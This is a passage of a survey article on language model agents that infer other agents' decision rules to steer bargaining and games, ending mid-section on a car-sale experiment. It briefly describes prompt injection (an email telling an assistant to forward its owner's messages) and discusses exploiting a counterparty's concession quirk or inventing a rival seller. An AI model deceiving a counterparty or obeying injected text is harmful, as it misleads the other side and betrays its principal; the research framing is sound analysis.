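# Language model agents that steer other agents by modeling how they decide

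## What it means to steer an agent by modeling its decisions

When two AI agents bargain, trade or play a game, each can gain by working out how the other decides. For example, a buyer's agent may notice that a seller's agent lowers its price after every refusal, and keep refusing until the price is low. *Opponent modeling* is inferring another agent's policy, beliefs or preferences in order to predict what it will do. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does given what it has seen so far. *Steering* is using such predictions to choose moves or messages for their effect on the other agent's decisions. The other agent is the *counterparty*, and the person or organization an agent acts for is its *principal*.

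The idea is much older than language models. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) traces it to the beginnings of game theory and to early work on chess. The standard chess program used minimax, which chooses moves as if the opponent will never err. Researchers noticed that real players have biases and limited time to think, and that a program that accounted for those limits could get better results than minimax. Unlike a chess opponent, a language model agent bases its decisions on text, some of which the counterparty writes.

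### The agent and its context

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text and then produces text, piece by piece, in response to what it reads. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use to complete a task, whereas a chatbot just answers a question. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats. Besides the model, it has a harness (its instructions and guardrails), tools it can use, and an environment it runs in. A purchasing agent, for example, might have instructions that name the item and the maximum price, and a tool that sends offers.

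The trained model normally stays the same from one offer to the next, but its *context* changes. The context is everything the model reads before it acts, which according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* includes instructions, tools, outside data and the message history. Two copies of one model can therefore negotiate quite differently if their instructions differ, and a single copy can behave differently in round eight than in round one because the history has grown. The policy belongs to the model and its context together. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of price negotiation, defines a policy as a function π: S → A from information states to actions. A state consists of the public history of offers and messages, the agent's private information (such as its own price limit) and its current belief about the other side.

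The code that Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) published for the bargaining experiments in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* shows how the counterparty gets into that history. The program keeps a separate history for each of two agents. When the first agent writes a message, the program adds it to that agent's history as its own words and to the second agent's history as incoming text, in the slot a chatbot uses for its human user's words. The second agent reads its history and replies. Neither agent ever sees the other's instructions or reasoning. The same holds for agents that meet over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in April 2025 to let agents with different owners find each other and do business. A counterparty therefore cannot read the policy it faces, but it can write into the policy's input and observe the output. The A2A Project warns developers in its *a2a-samples*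 repository to treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted.

Wording alone can shift what an agent agrees to. Zhang and colleagues had 13 language models bargain with a simulated counterpart whose prices came from a formula, while a separate model put each move into words. In some versions the wording carried real hints about how tough the counterpart was, and matching versions left them out. Although the hints should have helped, results from May 2026 show that all 13 models captured a smaller share of the available gain with them. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was clearly larger than chance for nine of the 13. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to models conceding too much after warm wording and reacting badly to pressure.

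None of this requires *prompt injection*, where someone places text in a model's context that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward its owner's messages. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a Claude agent negotiating for one person against an agent that represents another. Claude need not follow the other agent's instructions, and should treat instructions inside documents or tool results as information. An agent could meet that standard perfectly and still be open to steering, because it has to consider the other agent's offers and arguments to bargain.

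### Best responses, equilibria and repeated play

A *best response* is the policy that earns an agent the most against a given policy of the other side. If every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, and no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, earning 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So in a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and modeling the other player doesn't help, because defecting is the best move whatever the model predicts.

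That changes in a *repeated game*, where the same players meet over several rounds and a policy can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose there are ten rounds. Against a player that always cooperates, the best response is to defect every time, for 50 points. Suppose instead that the other player starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move. Constant defection against this copier earns 5 points once and then 1 point nine times, for a total of 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, the highest possible score against it. An agent that mistakes the copier for the player that always cooperates, and so defects every time, earns 18 points less than it could have. An agent can also steer the copier, because the agent's move in one round determines the copier's move in the next.

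### A seller that always moves halfway

In bargaining over a price, a party's *reservation price* is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal, which is the highest such price for a buyer and the lowest for a seller. If the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, the prices in between form the *zone of possible agreement*, where both sides are better off than with no deal. At a price *p*, the buyer gains its reservation price minus *p* and the seller gains *p* minus its own reservation price, so the two gains always add up to the width of the zone. In the bargaining experiments of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the zone ran from $225,000 to $235,000, so there was $10,000 to divide, and human pairs reliably settled near the midpoint.

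Suppose a seller's agent starts by asking 100 and will not go below 40. Each round it moves its ask halfway toward the buyer's latest offer, and it accepts that offer once the gap is under 5. The buyer values the item at 90 and opens at 50. The zone of possible agreement runs from 40 to 90, so there are 50 points of gain to share.

If the buyer also splits the difference, the two meet at 75, and the buyer gains 15 and the seller 35. A buyer who knows the seller's rule instead offers 50 and stays there. The ask falls to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, then 53.13. The gap is now 3.13, and the seller accepts 50. The buyer gains 40 and the seller 10. The total gain is still 50, but 25 points have moved from the seller to the buyer because the buyer knew how the seller would react to an offer that did not change.

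The buyer can do even better by holding at an offer below 50. If the buyer stays at some offer *b*, the ask after *n* rounds is *b* + (100 − *b*)/2ⁿ. The gap halves every round whatever *b* is, so the ask falls toward any offer above the seller's floor. A buyer who opened at 41 and stayed there would see the ask fall to 70.5, 55.75, 48.38 and 44.69, and would then buy at 41.

| How the buyer plays | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
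|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the difference | 75 | 15 | 35 |
| Opens at 50 and holds | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Opens at 41 and holds | 41 | 49 | 1 |

The buyer knows from the concession rule that waiting works, but to get the price from 50 down to 41 it also needs to know the seller's floor. Without that, it can't tell how low it can safely go, and an offer of 35 would have produced no sale. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) includes a rule-based counterparty that, if the agent under test reveals its reservation price, offers that price and does not budge. This counterparty is deliberately harsher than the language models of the time, which often failed to exploit a reservation price even when they had it. The halfway rule is easy to fix, for instance by having the seller concede only when the buyer does.

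### The four steps

In the example, the buyer knew the rule from the start. Usually the steering agent has to learn it, and the process has four steps: observe the other agent, build a model of how it decides, search for the move with the best predicted reply, and make that move and update the model.

*Observe.* The buyer offers 50 and sees the seller lower the ask from 100 to 75. Records of earlier sales are also observations. In this example, the buyer has already learned from them that this seller closes once the gap between offer and ask is under 5.

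Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes in some part of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action or a general type like "aggressive". If a seller asks 100, a buyer offers 50, and the seller drops to 75, the seller could be moving halfway to the offer, taking off 25 each round, or cutting its price by a quarter. If the buyer stays at 50, those three rules predict a next ask of 62.5, 50 and 56.25. When the seller then asks 62.5, only the halfway rule of the three still fits.

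*Search.* The buyer now uses the model to predict the result of each possible move. Accepting 62.5 would gain it 27.5. Raising its offer to 58 would narrow the gap to 4.5 and close the deal at once, for a gain of 32. Holding at 50 should take two more rounds and gain 40, so the buyer holds. If each extra round cost it 5, holding would net 30, and offering 58 would be better.

*Act and update.* The buyer holds its offer and expects the ask to fall from 62.5 to 56.25. If it does, the buyer keeps its model of the seller. If the ask stays at 62.5, something in the model is wrong and the buyer has to revise it. This step matters more when the counterparty is less steady. Albrecht and Stone distinguish agents whose behavior is fixed from agents that change as they learn. They also distinguish agents that always make the same choice in the same situation from agents that choose partly at random.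 The halfway seller is fixed and predictable, which makes it the easiest case to model. A language model often picks its words partly at random, and its context grows with every message, so a model of it can become outdated within one negotiation.

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds the full loop out of language models. The agent watches what the opponent does, and a language model proposes a chain of reasons that could have led from what was visible to that action. The system stores these chains as a graph, keeps the ones that recur, and uses the graph to predict the opponent's next action before choosing its own. It saves reasoning for reuse only if the resulting prediction came true. Cao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a game where players pick a number from 1 to 100 and the one closest to 80% of the average wins. The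 full system cut the average prediction error from 43.0% to 25.3% and raised the win rate from 0.04 to 0.61. Cao and colleagues note that the graph records dependencies in observed behavior and may not match how the opponent actually reasons. Such a mismatch hardly matters for steering as long as the predictions are accurate.

A language model can also do the search step in plain language. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), a language model's prompt contains the rules of a game and a written summary of the opponent's average policy so far. The model then writes a best response in words, a policy intended to win as often as possible against that average. The method adapts fictitious play, an idea from 1951 in which each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each move as often as it has in the past.

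Building a model of another agent and acting on it are separate skills. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs whose beliefs and move probabilities the researchers knew exactly. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 what the opponent believed about GPT-5.4's next move, it chose the best available action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%, though over only 54 decisions. Asking it to write down its own estimate of that belief brought no reliable improvement, so the weak step in this game was modeling the opponent.

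Results from price negotiation are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each model's earnings fell short of those of a computed near-ideal policy, and how much of that gap closed as they supplied more information. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of each type of counterpart, based on the evidence so far, closed 1% of the gap, while giving it the counterpart's actual type closed all of it. For the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even when it was given the type, because it still failed to make good offers. The games themselves probably explain part of the contrast with hide-and-seek, since a good forecast makes it trivial to choose a hiding place but not to plan ten rounds of offers.

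### Generic tactics and honest bargaining

A stubborn buyer that offers every seller 50 and never changes its offer also gets the item for 50 from the halfway seller, without modeling anything. But if a seller walks away after two unchanged offers, the stubborn buyer gets nothing, while a buyer with a good model of that seller raises its offer in time. A high payoff is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands its counterparty.

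The experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues included three simple programs that ignore the counterpart's behavior and give up a fixed percentage of their remaining room with each offer. The one that conceded 30% captured 38.7% of the available gain, about twice GPT-4o-mini's 18.9%, though well short of the 69.4% captured by the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Xie and colleagues found that a model could play better after training and still predict its opponent poorly. After they trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games, it earned more against its training opponent in both roles. Yet on a small set of test games, its forecasts of the opponent's moves were still worse than a constant guess of fifty-fifty, with a mean squared error of 0.131 against 0.052.

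The line between steering and honest bargaining is harder to draw, because honest bargainers predict each other all the time, and doing so can benefit both sides. In one of Albayaydh and Zhao's tasks, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, while the second values A at 1 and B at 2. An even split of both goods gives each agent 150 points. If each works out what the other prefers, the first can take all of A and the second all of B, for 200 points each. Both would accept that deal even if they knew all the facts.

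The halfway seller would not accept 50 if it knew all the facts. Its buyer is willing to pay up to 90, and it sells at 50 because of a quirk in how it moves its price. A fair working test for the kind of steering that should worry an agent's principal is whether the counterparty would still make the concession if it knew how the other side had arrived at its move. Steering can fail this test without any lying. A buyer who repeats "50" has said nothing false, and many people would call it ordinary hard bargaining. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, which seems to permit holding at 50 but rule out inventing a rival seller who asks 45. A seller's principal who relies on the buyer's honesty would still be 25 points worse off than under an even split of the difference.

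## Learning another agent's decision rule from its behavior

In the earlier example, a buyer needed only two price cuts to identify the halfway seller, because the seller always followed its rule and the buyer had only three rules to choose from. Most counterparties are less regular, and the buyer isn't given a list of their possible rules. An agent can draw up its own list of plausible types and update how likely it considers each one as evidence comes in. It can also write a program that imitates the counterparty, and revise the program whenever the two behave differently.

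### Weighing candidate types

Suppose a buyer thinks that a seller's agent is either soft or firm. A soft agent cuts its price after 80% of refusals, and a firm one after 30%. The buyer at first considers the two types equally likely. To apply Bayes' rule, the buyer multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that an agent of that type would have done what the seller's agent just did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

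| What the seller just did | Probability that it is soft | Chance of a cut after the next refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 55% |
| Cut its price | 73% | 66% |
| Cut its price again | 88% | 74% |
| Held its price | 67% | 64% |

One hold weakens the buyer's belief that the seller is soft but doesn't reverse it, since even a soft seller holds one time in five. The buyer uses the last column to compare refusing again with accepting, which it can do without being sure of the seller's type.

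A buyer that relies on the whole history can be slow to detect that the seller has changed. After ten cuts in a row, the odds favor the soft type by about 18,000 to 1. If a firm agent then takes over, the buyer must see eight holds in a row before it considers the firm type more likely. A buyer that looks only at the last four rounds would switch after two holds, but it would also sometimes mistake a soft seller for a firm one, because a soft seller holds at least twice in four rounds 18% of the time. *SAGE* (2026) describes a game-playing system that keeps both kinds of belief, one from the whole history and one from recent play. The system's language model receives both, along with a reference strategy from game theory, and decides whether to adapt.

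A language model can also do the inference itself. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), a language model reads the history of a repeated game each round, rewritten from the opponent's point of view, and picks one strategy for the opponent from a fixed list. The language model doesn't pick the agent's move directly. Instead, the agent simulates how the game would continue against that strategy and chooses its move from the results.

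Any such list of types has to include the right one. If the seller holds its price whenever the buyer's message sounds eager, neither "soft" nor "firm" is correct, and the buyer will confidently settle on an average of the two without learning that the seller is responding to its tone.

Some types also look the same until someone tests them. Take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with the same points. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the opponent might be a player that always cooperates. It might be the copier that repeats the other side's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Or it might play win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating a move that earned 3 or 5 points and switching after 0 or 1. All three cooperate for as long as the other side does, so a longer record of cooperation would not help. A single defection, followed by two rounds of cooperation, separates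 them:

| Opponent | Its moves in the two rounds after the defection | Tester's points over the three rounds (9 without the test) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperate, cooperate | 11 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defect, cooperate | 8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defect, defect | 5 |

The test can cost up to 4 points, which may be worth paying if many rounds remain.

### Programs as models of other agents

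A program can express almost any rule, including exceptions, thresholds and memory of past rounds, so an agent that writes programs doesn't depend on a ready-made menu. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, combined program writing with Bayes' rule in a method named ROTE. A language model reads what an agent has seen and done, and writes many short Python programs that could have produced that behavior. ROTE then weights each program λ by how well it explains the history *h*:

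p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) × ∏ p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

Here oᵢ is what the agent observed at step *i*, aᵢ is what it did, and p(λ) is the program's probability before any evidence, which is higher for shorter programs. Each program predicts one action per step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, so that one slip by the agent doesn't rule out a good program. With six possible actions and ε set to 0.1, for example, a correct prediction counts as 0.9 and a wrong one as 0.02, so one extra miss makes a program 45 times less likely. To forecast the next action, ROTE runs the most probable programs and combines their predictions, weighted by probability.

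Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where scripted agents patrolled or moved colored blocks, and human volunteers acted out the same ten scripts. Using a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, ROTE predicted the next moves about as well as human observers did. It beat both a neural network trained to imitate the agents and language models that predicted the next action directly. People were still better at anticipating some goal-directed behavior, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE also did better than the alternatives in a household simulator where language models controlled the agents doing the chores.

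Programs are also useful for steering because they take little compute to run once written. A buyer with a program that imitates the seller can test thousands of sequences of offers on it before making a real one. ROTE was able to reuse its programs when a scripted agent appeared on an unfamiliar map. It predicted the agent's next ten moves less accurately than before, but more accurately than the other methods did.

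### RevengeBench: copying a hidden program

ROTE bases its predictions on several programs. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, June 2026) set language models the harder task of writing a single program that acts like a hidden one. The hidden programs came from CodeClash, a tournament in which language models write code to play games against each other. Rahmani and colleagues collected nearly 15,000 of these programs, threw out broken ones and near-copies, and kept 40 for each of five games. They had the 40 play each other and chose the 15 highest-rated in each game as targets, for a total of 75 programs of 29 to 443 lines.

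The five games differ a lot in what a player decides. In BattleSnake, the player moves a snake in one of four directions each turn. In Halite, the player gives orders to many cells of a map at once. RoboCode players steer, aim and fire a tank, and RobotRumble players command a squad of robots. The fifth game is poker.

The learner is a language model with a command line, and it works for five rounds of up to 30 steps each. Every round it receives records of 20 games between the target and opponents drawn from the other 39 programs, along with a list of the situations in which its current program chose differently from the target. In the passive version, it receives nothing else. In the active version, it may also write up to five opponents per round, called probes, and watch the target play against them. It can't place the target directly in a position, so to see what the target does there,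 it has to write a probe whose play leads to that position.

In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 saw the target go up where a snake chasing food should have gone left. It then looked at a position where two moves would both bring the snake closer to food. From this it concluded that the target avoids unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves in a tie.

To score a copy, Rahmani and colleagues compare its action with the target's in every position of a set of held-out games, and average the distance between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. In BattleSnake the distance is 0 for the same direction and 1 for any other. Poker has finer steps: betting 90 chips when the target bets 100 adds very little, while folding adds the full 1. The score is

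1 − D_min / D₀

where D₀ is the distance of a simple starter program and D_min is the lowest distance the learner reached in any round. A learner that starts at 0.60 and gets down to 0.15 has closed 75% of the distance. Counting the best round flatters the learners somewhat, because their edits often made things worse. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of the targets ended with a copy that was worse than an earlier one.

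Twelve models closed between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the distance. Near-perfect copies were rare, and no model closed 99% or more of the distance on more than seven of the 75 targets. Targets that played better were only slightly harder to copy (rank correlation 0.10). Poker was the easiest game for most models, and scores in RobotRumble ranged from 5% to 72%.

The 72% reflects a deliberately basic setup, and higher scores are possible. GPT-5.5 reached 83% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at high reasoning effort. The better tool and the extra reasoning contributed about equally. Small gaps between models mean little, however. Across five runs of Gemma 4 31B on every target, the ranking of targets by difficulty was stable in BattleSnake and poker but mostly noise in the other three games.

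### Watching against probing

Rahmani and colleagues compared active and passive learning for four models. They also tried a method inspired by ROTE, in which the model writes five independent programs after a single round of observation and the one that fits best is kept. The table shows the average remaining distance, so lower is better.

| Model | Watching and probing | Watching only | Best of five guesses |
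|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 | No valid code |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 | No valid code |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro gained much from probing. GPT-5 improved by 0.01, which is too small a difference to rely on with one run per target. The other two gained nothing on average, and in BattleSnake GPT-5.4-mini did clearly worse with probes (0.32) than without (0.21).

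The likely reason is that a probe is a small experiment that the learner has to design, code and interpret. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that stayed away from walls, reasoning that a longer game would show the target in more kinds of positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stood still. Weaker models also wrote probes that crashed more often, which used up their allowance and taught them nothing.

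Judging by the last column, revising a program against fresh games appears to have helped more than probing did, although the five guesses were also based on less data. Raw game records helped too, since GPT-5.4-mini's remaining distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35 when it received written summaries of the target's behavior instead.

Watching probably worked so well because the target met 20 randomly chosen opponents every round, so the learner saw its reactions to a wide range of play. Records of real negotiations are less helpful. Jiang and Wang (2026) point out in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* that people tend to concede when they already expect a deal. A model trained on such records may learn that concessions precede agreements and wrongly predict that conceding now would produce one. In their notation, records give P(Y | h, a), the chance of response *Y* after history *h* when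 someone chose move *a*. An agent choosing its next move needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the chance of *Y* if it sets the move to *a*. Assigning moves at random makes the two probabilities equal.

Jiang and Wang reviewed 113 works from 1999 to 2026 and found only two, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots, whose main evaluation checked a forecast against a real person's response to a move chosen by the system or the experimenter. None of the 25 works on language models included such a test. Jiang and Wang propose one for negotiation, in which a system records its forecasts, then randomly either concedes an item or repeats its offer with a justification, and checks whether the person accepts. No one has run this test yet, and the evidence that language models can predict counterparties comes mainly from tests on programs and other models.

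### What a recovered program is worth

A copy that closes 70% of the distance might still be useless for beating the original. Rahmani and colleagues therefore had five models write programs to defeat 20 of the targets in four of the games. The models revised their programs over five rounds of 30 games each. Some challengers received only the rules of the game, others also received the recovered code, and a third group received the target's true source code.

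For all five models, the average win rate was higher with the target's recovered code than in blind play, and higher still with its true code. A blind challenger can learn about the target only by playing it. With recovered code, the challenger knows many of the target's habits before the first game and can plan for them, and the true code corrects the errors in the recovered copy. The tests used the targets that had been recovered best, so the average copy would presumably help less.

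Weaker models gained the most from seeing the true code. GPT-5 did almost as well blind (without the code) as with it, and its early advantage from the code faded over the five rounds as it worked out good counters by playing. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast improved little through play, and their advantage from the code lasted. Rahmani and colleagues also report that the gain was larger where the blind win rate was lower. This is partly because the gain is the win rate with code minus the blind win rate, so an unlucky blind run makes the gain look bigger.

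These targets were fixed programs that did not adapt, hide their strategy or react to being probed. A counterparty that could do any of these things would be harder to copy.

Different programs can behave alike in every situation the learner sees, so the learner cannot always tell which one it is observing. Suppose one halfway seller has a floor of 40 and another has a floor of 49. They behave identically toward a buyer who never offers less than 50, and a copy of either would match those records perfectly, but they respond differently to an offer of 41. A steering agent searching for a better move tends to reach untested situations like this one, where an accurate copy would be most useful but the learned copy can be most wrong.

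### Opponents that adapt

In the hide-and-seek experiments that Xie and colleagues published in October 2026, the opponents learn during the game. Each match has 50 rounds, and in each round both players pick one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's points are the reverse. Some opponents follow simple habits such as win-stay, lose-shift. Others model the player they face. The most basic kind estimates how often the player picks each place, the next level assumes the player is making such estimates too, and a third level reasons about that.

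Because the opponents are known algorithms, the researchers could compute, for every round, the probability *b* that the opponent assigns to the model picking place 1 and the probability *q* that the opponent will pick place 1 itself. This let them measure separately how many points a model earned, how well it forecast *q*, and how well it tracked *b*.

A seeker can easily choose well and earn well without understanding its opponent. If *q* is 0.9, a seeker who forecasts 0.51 and a seeker who forecasts 0.9 both choose place 1 and earn the same, although only the second forecast is accurate. Xie and colleagues saw this with Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to beat one habit, win-stay, lose-shift. After 600 updates of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, it earned 38 points per match as seeker and 33 as hider against an opponent with that habit. Against the third-level opponent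 it earned about 1 point in either role, and against GPT-5.4 it lost 9 as seeker and 18 as hider.

GPT-5.4 had difficulty estimating *b*. When the researchers replaced its estimate with the true value, it chose the best action 96.3% of the time instead of 66.7%, and the mean squared error of its forecast of *q* fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Values of *b* taken from other matches led to worse choices than the true ones, so the improvement depended on the values being correct. However, these figures come from decisions in only six recorded matches, and a player who knows what the opponent expects needs only a simple rule to respond well.

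GPT-5.4 also had little trouble with the calculation. When it was given the opponent's exact updating rules, 52 of its 54 forecasts came within 0.001 of the true value. Without the rules, in a separate set of 24 matches, its reports of *b* had a squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 that always answering fifty-fifty would have produced. The histories did contain usable information, since a predictor trained on other matches forecast *q* with an error of 0.019, against 0.059 for GPT-5.4, though the predictor had the advantage of practice on this game.

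Training a model to forecast *q* directly helps to some extent. Xie and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, and its error was only 0.012 when the prompt included the opponent's type and settings. Without those details, the error rose to 0.052. Further training that omitted them from half the examples reduced the error by about a third compared with training that always included them, though forecasts of the most basic learner got worse.

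A model may also have picked up more than its stated beliefs show. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple linear models to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, from the activity inside three open language models. In four of five tasks, this readout was more accurate than the model's own answer to the same question. The readout of an opponent's strategy may reflect little more than a count of past moves, since a linear model that saw only the move history did nearly as well. But the history alone gave results close to chance for an opponent's type, where counting moves is not enough.

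Sobotka and colleagues found that these internal estimates gave extra weight to the first and latest rounds and moved away from Bayes' rule as a game went on. An agent that behaves differently at the start of a long negotiation than in the middle could therefore mislead such a model. The language models also used their estimates poorly, since acting optimally on the decoded estimates would have raised their payoff in about 95% of games. Bargaining agents likewise often fail to use correct knowledge of the other side. When an opponent learns, an agent can also choose its moves partly to influence what the opponent learns.

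### Recognizing how language models play

Researchers have also applied this kind of inference to language models. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognize four strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. The training games were artificial, and in some of them the players made a random mistake 5% of the time. The best classifier, a neural network that reads the moves in order, identified the strategy correctly in about 94% of these noisy games. The researchers then applied it to games between language models and kept the classifications with confidence above 90%.

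The labels differed between models. Win-stay, lose-shift accounted for 46.5% of the labels for Llama 3.1 405B, while the most common label for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was always cooperate, at 31.7%. GPT-4o had the lowest share of always defect, at 10.2%. No label was clearly the most common for Mistral Large. The labels also varied with the language of the game, and always defect was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. Another agent that recognizes the model but ignores its prompt could therefore misjudge the model's policy.

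These shares are rough. The 94% figure applies to artificial players that follow one of the four strategies, and nobody knows the correct label for a language model. Dropping the less confident cases also removes the games in which a model was following none of the four strategies. The types that look alike under mutual cooperation are hard to tell apart here too, so Huynh and colleagues added rules that assign every strategy consistent with a game. A record of steady cooperation can therefore count toward several strategies at once.

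Programs can describe a decision rule in more detail than four labels can. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had language models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots with exploitable patterns, and compared them with people who had played the same bots in an earlier study. The researchers then searched for short programs that predict each player's next move, using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the better ones. Frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, won more often than people. The program that best described Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate model of its opponent than the program for humans, and also accounted for what other moves would have earned.

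The same procedure could give a steering agent a readable, runnable model of a language model counterparty, but it needs a lot of data. Wang and colleagues collected 90,000 choices from each language model, while one negotiation yields perhaps ten. An agent with access to the same model could gather the data in advance, but it would still lack the counterparty's private instructions.

When each encounter provides little data, an agent benefits from keeping what it learned in earlier ones. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 play poker against each other in 20 sessions of up to 100 hands. In half the sessions, the agents could keep notes in a file between hands. They received advice on poker strategy in half the sessions with notes and half the sessions without. A language model rated the notes from 0 (nothing about any opponent) to 5 (reasoning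 about what an opponent thinks of the note-taker). A rating of 3 meant that the notes contained predictions, such as that a player who checks after betting is probably weak.

Agents with memory usually reached level 3 or higher within 20 hands, whether or not they had the poker advice. Agents without memory stayed at level 0 in all ten of their sessions. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of opponent modeling. However, the difference is partly a result of the design, because the levels were assigned by rating written notes, and the agents without memory were not allowed to write any.

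The agents' play is better evidence. Agents with memory and poker advice followed a standard conservative chart for opening moves in 67% of cases, compared with 79% for agents with only the advice, which is consistent with the first group adjusting to particular opponents. One agent noted that a player called Doyle folds under pressure late in a hand, then kept raising with weak cards until Doyle folded. But when Lin and Hou checked 56 such descriptions against actual play, only 55.4% were right about the direction of a player's tendency, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. More emphatic descriptions did tend to be about players who were unusual. All the players were copies of one model, so they may have had few lasting differences.

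## Turning knowledge of the other side into a better deal

An agent that knows what its counterparty wants still has to get something in return for providing it. Suppose a car seller learns that the buyer badly wants fast delivery, which costs the seller little. The buyer may welcome fast delivery either free or for an extra $1,000, but the seller gains only if it charges. In experiments, language model agents have often given such things away, and in one set of price negotiations they did better when they knew less.

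### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each agent had its own random weights for these terms, and its utility was the weighted sum, rescaled so that 0 was its walk-away point and 1 was its ideal contract.

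They ran 100 negotiations in each of four versions, which differed in who received a list of the other side's preferences. The list sorted the preferences into critical, important and flexible, without giving exact weights. They also prompted the agents that received it to use it by demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly needed and offering just enough to get a yes.

| Who had the other side's preferences | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
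|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. These averages leave out failed negotiations. If each failure counts as 0 for both sides, the buyer's gain disappears and the seller's loss grows to about 0.07.

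The pattern was similar with DeepSeek-R1, another open model from 2025. An informed seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070 and lowered its own by 0.016, this time without extra failures. Informed buyers gained only 0.016 with Qwen3-235B and lost 0.013 with DeepSeek-R1.

The agents did take in the list of the other side's preferences. A separate language model read their private reasoning and extracted what they believed about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most heavily weighted preferences and got the direction right. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. That is easy when the answers are in the prompt, but it means the problem came later, when the agents had to choose offers.

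### Concessions without a return

To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues computed two numbers each time an agent revised its offer. The first measures how far the agent moved toward what it thought the other side wanted:

c = Σ max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

The sum runs over the terms that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. Δ_f is the change in the agent's offer on term *f*, as a fraction of that term's range, and d_f is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent thinks the other side prefers. The second number measures what the agent gained on its own top *K* priorities in the same revision, where θ_k is its weight on priority *k*:

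g = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

For example, a seller's top two priorities might be a high price and a low trade-in value, and it might believe that the buyer wants a lower price. If the seller cuts the price by 0.2 and changes nothing else, its concession *c* is 0.2 and its own gain *g* is −0.1. If it also lowers the trade-in value by 0.3, *g* becomes (−0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.05, so the seller gets something in return for its concession.

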